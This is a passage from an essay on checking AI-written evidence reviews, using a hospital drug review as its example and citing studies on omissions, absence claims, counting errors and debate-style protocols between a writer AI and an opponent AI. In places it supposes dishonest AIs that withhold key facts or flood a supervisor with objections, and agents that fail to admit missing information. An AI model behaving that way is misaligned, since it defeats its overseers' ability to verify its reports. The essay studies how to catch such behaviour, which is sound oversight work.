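Without a written standard, AI models don't agree very well on which facts are important. Two models that graded the same facts for Fox and colleagues had a kappa of 0.18, barely above chance. With a written standard, two models from different families reached 0.66, although they also graded a different set of facts. A physician who co-wrote the paper then graded ten facts that the method had called critical. The physician called one of them critical at first and six after considering more context, but judged all ten clinically important.

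The results depend heavily on how important a missing fact must be for a note to be flagged. When the researchers also flagged notes that lacked a fact from the next grade down, they caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes leave out many moderately important facts.

Lin and colleagues base their standard of importance on what clinicians included in past summaries. They had GPT-5-mini label which sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital admissions were covered by the clinicians' summaries, then trained a small model to predict this for new admissions. When an AI writes a summary, their system, OmitEHR, ranks every sentence in the record and takes the top 100. Another AI checks whether the summary covers each of them, and the system shows clinicians any that are missing.

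Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, with importance judged from clinicians' past decisions. At least one reviewer confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful omissions (56.4%), and both confirmed 71 (28.4%). When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%, so clinicians' past decisions identified meaningful omissions better than the model did. Checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents.

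The clinicians disagreed about 70 of the 250 candidates, so even experts who can see the omitted sentence often differ about whether a summary needed it. They also saw a short AI-written explanation with each candidate, which may have influenced them. There were no control items to measure how often they would have confirmed a sentence that didn't matter. Nobody read the full records to count the omissions that OmitEHR missed.

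Checking only the 100 top-ranked sentences keeps the number of AI checks from growing with the record, but longer records then have more important sentences that go unchecked. On average, the top 100 included about 52% of the sentences labeled important. A system that learns from past summaries will also learn their gaps, so if clinicians seldom recorded a certain side effect, the system will rank it low.

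Before the AI starts, the hospital could itself write a short list of what the review must report for each trial. The list might include deaths, serious side effects, dropouts and funding, which would make a table of 160 entries for 40 reports. If the entry for serious side effects in trial 31 were empty, it would work like the marker in the poems, and the hospital can create that entry without knowing what is missing. The table would grow with the number of trials, but it would be quick to scan for blanks. It wouldn't help with a harm that nobody thought to ask about, and an entry that reads "none reported" is a claim about a whole report, which the doctor can't confirm from one passage.

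### An opponent that names the missing fact

A second AI that had read the reports could object that the review leaves out the two liver failures on page 9 of trial 31. The doctor can open that page and confirm them in about a minute. The writer can answer the objection by pointing to a sentence in the review that mentions them. If it can't, the doctor can treat them as missing without rereading all 4,000 words.

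Judges of consultancies had no opponent to point out the key passages that dishonest advisers withheld. An opponent doesn't have to produce a complete list, and the doctor doesn't have to know what to ask for, although the opponent may still miss something.

The doctor still has to decide whether the omission matters, but now for one fact instead of 1,320. A useful test is whether the fact could change the decision. The doctor has an advantage over both AIs in judging this, because the doctor knows what the hospital will use the drug for and which risks it would accept. The writer might reply that both patients already had hepatitis and point to the table that shows it. The doctor would then decide whether two cases that the drug may not have caused warrant a warning in the review.

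Some omissions look harmless to a reader without the right training. Suppose trial 8 changed its main measure of success after the results were in, and the AI's text leaves this out. A reader who doesn't know that researchers can make a failed trial look successful this way may think the change is an administrative detail. The opponent can explain the problem, but then the doctor has to follow an argument as well as read a passage.

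A dishonest opponent could also raise too many objections for the doctor to check, since any review of this length leaves out hundreds of true facts. The hospital could limit the opponent to five objections and require it to put the most important first. At two minutes each, the doctor would spend ten minutes on them whether there were 40 reports or 400. If the doctor judges each omission by its effect on the decision and doesn't just count omissions, an opponent that used all five objections on mild headaches would waste its chance to win.

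The limit is a problem when the harm is spread out. If each of 23 reports recorded a few more cases of dizziness among treated patients than among the others, neither one case nor five would change the hospital's decision. The opponent would have to object to the pattern, and the doctor would have to check a claim about all 23 reports.

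## Claims that something is absent, universal or typical

A pattern of dizziness across 23 reports is an aggregate claim, meaning a claim about many sources together, and no single passage can confirm it. The same is true of "no report mentions liver damage", "every report finds less pain" and "27 of the 40 reports find better sleep". An opponent that has read the reports can dispute each of these cheaply, but in different ways:

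| Claim | What the opponent does | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|
| No report mentions liver damage | Shows a passage that mentions it | That passage |
| Every report finds less pain | Names a report that doesn't and challenges the writer to quote it | Whatever the writer quotes from that report |
| 27 of the 40 reports find better sleep | Names a report that the writer has counted wrongly | A passage from that report |

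The writer can support the claim about pain with one quotation from each report, but has nothing to quote for the claim about the liver if the reports don't discuss it. When the opponent finds nothing either, the doctor has to decide whether the search was good enough to justify a "no".

### When finding nothing justifies a "no"

Min, Edemacu and colleagues give a rule for this in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026). Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and let S(E) be the scope that the evidence covers. Finding nothing justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

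S(q) ⊆ S(E)

which means that S(E) contains everything in S(q). Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

Suppose someone asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A complete index of the conference's titles justifies a "no" if the phrase isn't in it. The top 20 results of a keyword search don't, because they are only part of the list. A complete index of the main track doesn't either, because the conference had other tracks.

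The claim about liver damage can fail in the same ways. An AI may have read all 40 abstracts, but the claim is about the reports. An AI that fetched the 20 passages most similar to "liver damage" has seen only part of the corpus. Even an AI that read every word can't conclude that no patient suffered liver damage, because some trials may never have tested for it. The rule also depends on the AI recognizing every mention it sees, including "raised transaminases".

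Database researchers distinguish a closed-world reading of a record, which treats whatever is missing as false, from an open-world reading, which treats it as unknown. If an airport's departure board shows no flight to Oslo today, there probably isn't one, but a traveller could have visited Oslo without mentioning it in a diary. In a trial report, the closed-world reading suits a table presented as a complete list of serious side effects, and the open-world reading suits the discussion section.

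The choice can change a result greatly. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Under a closed-world reading, nearly a third of the claims would have counted as false. Even the 1.2% may be too high. A person reviewed a balanced sample of 99 of the AI judge's verdicts, and the number of contradicted claims fell from 33 to 24.

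Auditors of automated systems face a similar problem with missing records. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a record that one search failed to retrieve from a record that is missing from everything the auditor holds. One valid copy is enough to show that a record exists, but to show that it is missing from everything, the auditor has to know which stores the search covered, how long they keep records and whether the index includes everything. Even then, the record may have arrived earlier and since disappeared.

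Wu and colleagues also point out that a list compiled from the records that arrived can't show which records should have arrived. So for the hospital, an AI's own list of 40 reports is poor evidence that the drug had only 40 trials. A trial register kept by somebody else would be much better evidence.

A program can enforce part of the coverage rule. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' logs for evidence that they met an obligation. The system certifies that the evidence is absent only if reviews of every page of the supplied log are complete and found nothing. If any review finds evidence, the system cannot certify absence, and if the search is unfinished, the answer remains unknown.

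If the 40 reports have 12 pages each, a similar certificate would contain 480 verdicts. Software could quickly confirm that none was missing, and the doctor could reread a few pages at about two minutes each. But the certificate would show only that an AI gave a verdict on every page, and those verdicts could still be wrong.

### Partial lists that look complete

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA to find out whether models apply the coverage rule. Its main part has 2,500 matched pairs. The two items in each pair have the same question and the same facts, neither mentions the thing in question, and they differ only in what the evidence covers. The evidence in one item covers the whole question, so the answer is "no", while the evidence in the other is partial, or complete for the wrong scope, so the answer is "unknown".

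Over-closure means answering "no" when the answer is unknown, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies a "no". The table compares the same models with no rule and with the rule plus an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Instructions | Over-closure | Under-closure | Both answers in a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No rule | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
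| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | No rule | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

These models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. Telling a model to answer "unknown" when unsure often reduced one kind of error but increased the other. For Qwen, adding this instruction to the rule cut over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%.

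When the evidence included an explicit statement of whether a list was complete, models with the rule and reasoning got both answers right in at least 94.9% of the pairs that contrasted complete with partial evidence. When the only clue was the type of source, they got both right in 6.4% to 15.1% of pairs. They treated a conference's "highlights digest" much like its "master index" and answered "no" from both.

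Some of these labels are debatable. A sentence saying that the master index "lists these paper titles" doesn't strictly rule out other titles, so a cautious reader might answer "unknown" to both versions. The researchers based the labels on how they had built the examples, and didn't have people label each one. But such caution doesn't explain the models' answers, which were nearly always "no".

The results were similar with real documents. With the rule and reasoning, all three models always recognized that one subsection of a drug label wasn't enough to answer a question about the whole section. They also usually recognized the limits of a label's "Highlights", which include a statement that they leave out information. But when given an incomplete list of titles from conference proceedings, Gemma answered "unknown" only 3.4% of the time, Haiku 27.8% and Qwen 66.5%.

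In another version of the test, each model had to fill in a completeness certificate with entries for what the question covers, what the evidence covers, and whether the evidence covers everything the question does. Qwen and Haiku did better with the certificate than with the rule alone, but Gemma did worse. When a certificate was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's).

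This suggests that the hospital shouldn't rely on the AI's own account of what it has read. The software that opens the files can log which reports and pages it gave the AI, and the review can include that log next to each negative claim.

### Finding the error in a count

Suppose the review claims that 27 of the 40 reports find better sleep, but only 24 do. The doctor can use the halving method from the example about prime numbers. The writer divides its total between two halves of the corpus. The two numbers must add up to 27, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong number. The writer then divides that half's number, and so on:

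| Reports in dispute | Writer's count | True count | How the writer splits its count | Part the opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 27 | 24 | 14 and 13 | 1–20 |
| 1–20 | 14 | 12 | 8 and 6 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 8 | 6 | 4 and 4 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 4 | 3 | 3 and 1 | 6–8 |
| 6–8 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 6–7 |
| 6–7 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 7 |

The doctor doesn't need to know the true counts. After six splits, only report 7 remains. The writer says report 7 shows better sleep, and so has to quote the passage that shows it. The doctor reads that passage. If the quotation looks doubtful, the doctor can read the whole report in 25 minutes. A corpus of 400 reports would need at most nine splits, and one of 4,000 would need at most twelve.

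Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to check a computation in one of their 2023 protocols. One AI states what the computation looked like at its midpoint, the other picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until a single step is left.

The mistake about report 7 shows that the writer's account is wrong, but not by how much. A writer who claimed 25 would lose in the same way as one who claimed 40. If the corpus is small enough, a list is more informative. The writer names the 27 reports and quotes a passage from each, and the opponent names every wrong entry it can find. If it finds three, the doctor reads those three passages and corrects the count to 24. The new count will be too low if the writer also left out reports that belong on the list.

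If the hospital only needs to know whether most of the reports find better sleep, checking a random sample of the list is enough, as in the earlier example of a two-thirds majority. If most reports did not find better sleep, checking nine of the 27 entries at random would expose at least one error about 96% of the time.

Halving works only if the corpus is closed and the writer and opponent agree on a test for "finds better sleep". If the corpus were open, the writer could answer a challenge by bringing in more reports. Suppose three reports found slightly better sleep, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The count is 27 with those reports and 24 without them. Without an agreed test, the two AIs could agree about every word of report 7 and still disagree about the count, so the hospital should set the test before either of them starts.

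The opponent must also have read the whole corpus to identify which half is wrong. Many systems that answer questions about a collection of documents read only a few passages from it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested such systems in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) with questions such as how many datasets a set of 45 research papers used for a particular purpose. The papers were mixed with many unrelated documents. Using GPT-4o-mini, a simple system that fetched the passages most similar to the question found 0.8% of the relevant ones. The researchers' own system, which can go back to passages it has discarded, found 21.1% with the same model and 49.0% with Gemini-3-Flash.

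This difference barely showed in the counts. The simple system's answers were off by 2.3 on average, and the more thorough system's by 3.2 with GPT-4o-mini. Without any documents, GPT-4o-mini was off by only 3.7. Most of the correct counts in the full set of questions were five or lower, so a guess was often close. The doctor can therefore learn very little from a plausible number about whether the AI counted. The correct counts may also be slightly off, because people checked only the candidates that an AI had not already ruled out.

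Reading everything doesn't guarantee a correct count either. In *Oolong* (2025), frontier models did poorly at combining information from long inputs, although those models are now old. An AI that records a verdict on each report and has a program count the verdicts should be more reliable than one that reads all 240,000 words and states a total.

### What a random sample can settle

A supervisor who trusts neither AI can estimate a share by reading reports chosen at random. To be within 10 percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence, the usual formula for the number of reports is

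n = 96 / (1 + 95/N)

where N is the size of the corpus. The 96 comes from 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², which assumes the hardest case, a true share of one half.

| Reports in the corpus | Reports to read | Time to read them | Time to read the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 12 hours | 17 hours |
| 400 | 78 | 33 hours | 167 hours |
| 4,000 | 94 | 39 hours | 1,667 hours |

Sampling saves little reading with 40 reports but nearly all of it with 4,000. The doctor couldn't read any of these samples in an hour, but a hospital could divide 94 reports among a few people. A margin of 10 points is also too wide to reliably distinguish the writer's 27 out of 40 (67.5%) from the true 24 (60%).

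Sampling is nearly useless for checking a claim that a single exception can refute. If only one of 4,000 reports mentions liver damage, a random sample of 94 has about a 2% chance of including it. A supervisor would need to read 3,800 reports to have a 95% chance of finding it. If none of the 94 mentions liver damage, the supervisor can be 95% confident only that at most about 3% of the reports do, or about 120 reports.

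Software can count some properties exactly, without a sample. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) gives an AI agent access to a large collection of Slovak web pages. The agent can get exact counts of recorded properties for every document, but it reads text only from a fixed subset of about two million documents, or one in 13. Similarly, the hospital's software could count exactly how many reports contain "liver" or "hepatic", and people could read a sample of those reports to estimate how many describe harm.

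### When the count is right and the conclusion is wrong

Readers will take "Most studies find that the drug improves sleep" as a judgement about the evidence as a whole, even though it sounds like a count. Suppose that 27 of 40 reports find better sleep. If 12 of those 27 describe the same three trials, only 18 separate trials found it, against 13 that didn't. If those 18 trials enrolled 50 patients each and the other 13 enrolled 1,000 each, the trials that found better sleep had 900 patients in total, compared with 13,000 in the trials that didn't.

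An opponent can show the doctor that two reports describe the same patients, perhaps by quoting the same registration number from both. It can also quote the size of each trial. But experts must use judgement to decide how much less a small or badly run trial should count, and two honest experts who agree on every number in the reports may still weigh the trials differently.

Adding up the studies for and against a claim can also mix answers to different questions, because studies differ in scope. For *SCIFACT-OPEN*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) searched 500,000 research abstracts for evidence on 279 scientific claims. Most of the evidence refuted the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract indicated that alcohol might lower the risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators compared the scope of claim and evidence in 206 cases and found a mismatch in 44%. Of the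 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had evidence on both sides, often because of such mismatches.

The evidence was also unevenly spread. Half of it concerned 34 of the 279 claims, and 125 claims had only one relevant abstract. For each of those 125, a statement about what "most studies find" would rest on a single study.

These figures come from an incomplete search, though. The annotators read only the 732 pairings of claim and abstract that four AI systems had ranked highest, and the researchers treated every unread pairing as containing no evidence. When they checked this method against 209 pairings they already knew were relevant, they found it would have picked out 171 of them (82%). The corpus was also a sample from about 6.5 million articles, so many of the claims for which they found evidence in only one abstract probably have more evidence elsewhere.

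AI systems that look at only a few papers do badly at judging what a field accepts. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain, such as that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. Ai, Wu and colleagues labelled each claim as supported or refuted according to the experts' records.

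On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts matched the labels 60.3% of the time when it was given one abstract from the experts' references, and 52.2% of the time when it was given five abstracts from a search. In both cases it marked too many claims as refuted, because it treated a lack of support in those few abstracts as evidence against the claim. This is also over-closure, and it is worse than in CROWN-QA because nothing indicated that five abstracts covered the literature.

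The researchers' own agent, ProClaim, did better by keeping a file of relevant facts, each linked to its paper and marked as supporting, opposing or neutral. A small separate model decides when the file contains enough evidence. ProClaim agreed with the labels on 73% of all the claims, compared with 68% for both Claude Code and Codex, two general-purpose agents that had the same tools for finding papers. On a sample of 200 claims, Sonnet scored 77% when given only the facts in the file, 70% with the full texts of the same papers where available, and 65% with their abstracts.

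Such a file would also help a supervisor, who could see which papers the agent had counted on each side and open any of them. But a label in these databases doesn't always mean that a field has weighed the evidence and reached a consensus. Some supported claims from one database had only two supporting publications. The "refuted" claims from another included interactions that its curators had removed in later releases, perhaps in some cases for lack of support.

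### Searching where nobody has a full list

No one has a complete list of everything published, let alone everything on the web, so a web search can't show that "no trial has ever reported liver damage", however long it takes. An honest writer can say only where and how it searched, and that it found no such trial.

AI agents often fail to say that they couldn't find something. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) tested 16 AI systems on tasks that included requests for information that wasn't available. One asked for the main arguments of an invented Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in farm irrigation. Others asked for a figure that some companies' reports left out. The best score on these tasks was 46.9%, with models from late 2025 and early 2026. The best scores on the other three kinds of task were even lower, so the agents struggled with much more than missing information.

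Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study on a question, can't list the whole literature either, so they search in a way that others can inspect and repeat. They normally decide in advance which databases, search terms and dates to use, and which studies will qualify. Afterwards they report how many records they found and why they excluded some. Two people often screen the records separately, so that one person's mistake doesn't exclude a study.

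Surveys of AI research use some of the same methods. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists the database it searched, eight search topics, the subject categories and a window from January 2024 to July 2026. A second search, for categories the first had covered poorly, added 128 papers to the original 1,419. A reader could therefore repeat the first search exactly and still miss relevant work.

*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) comes with its screening record, its rules for classifying studies and scripts that reproduce every count from the classifications, so an outsider can trace a count back to individual studies. However, the scripts can't show that the classifications are right, and a single author reviewed every entry. The paper also discloses that its sample ended up broader than its written rule for admitting studies. Publishing the rule lets readers notice this kind of departure.

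For the drug review, the AI could replace "no trial has ever reported liver damage" with a sentence that gives the two databases it searched, the date, the 12 terms it used for liver injury and the number of records it read (212). The doctor can see within a minute whether "transaminases" is among the terms. Someone else can run the search again, and could use a log of every query to check whether the AI ran the search it described.

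The hospital could also test its search as Wadden and colleagues tested theirs. If it already knows of 20 reports of liver injury from similar drugs, it can run the same search for those drugs and see how many of the reports turn up. A search that finds only 12 gives little reassurance. Even a search that finds all 20 could miss a report that uses unusual words or is in a database the search didn't cover.
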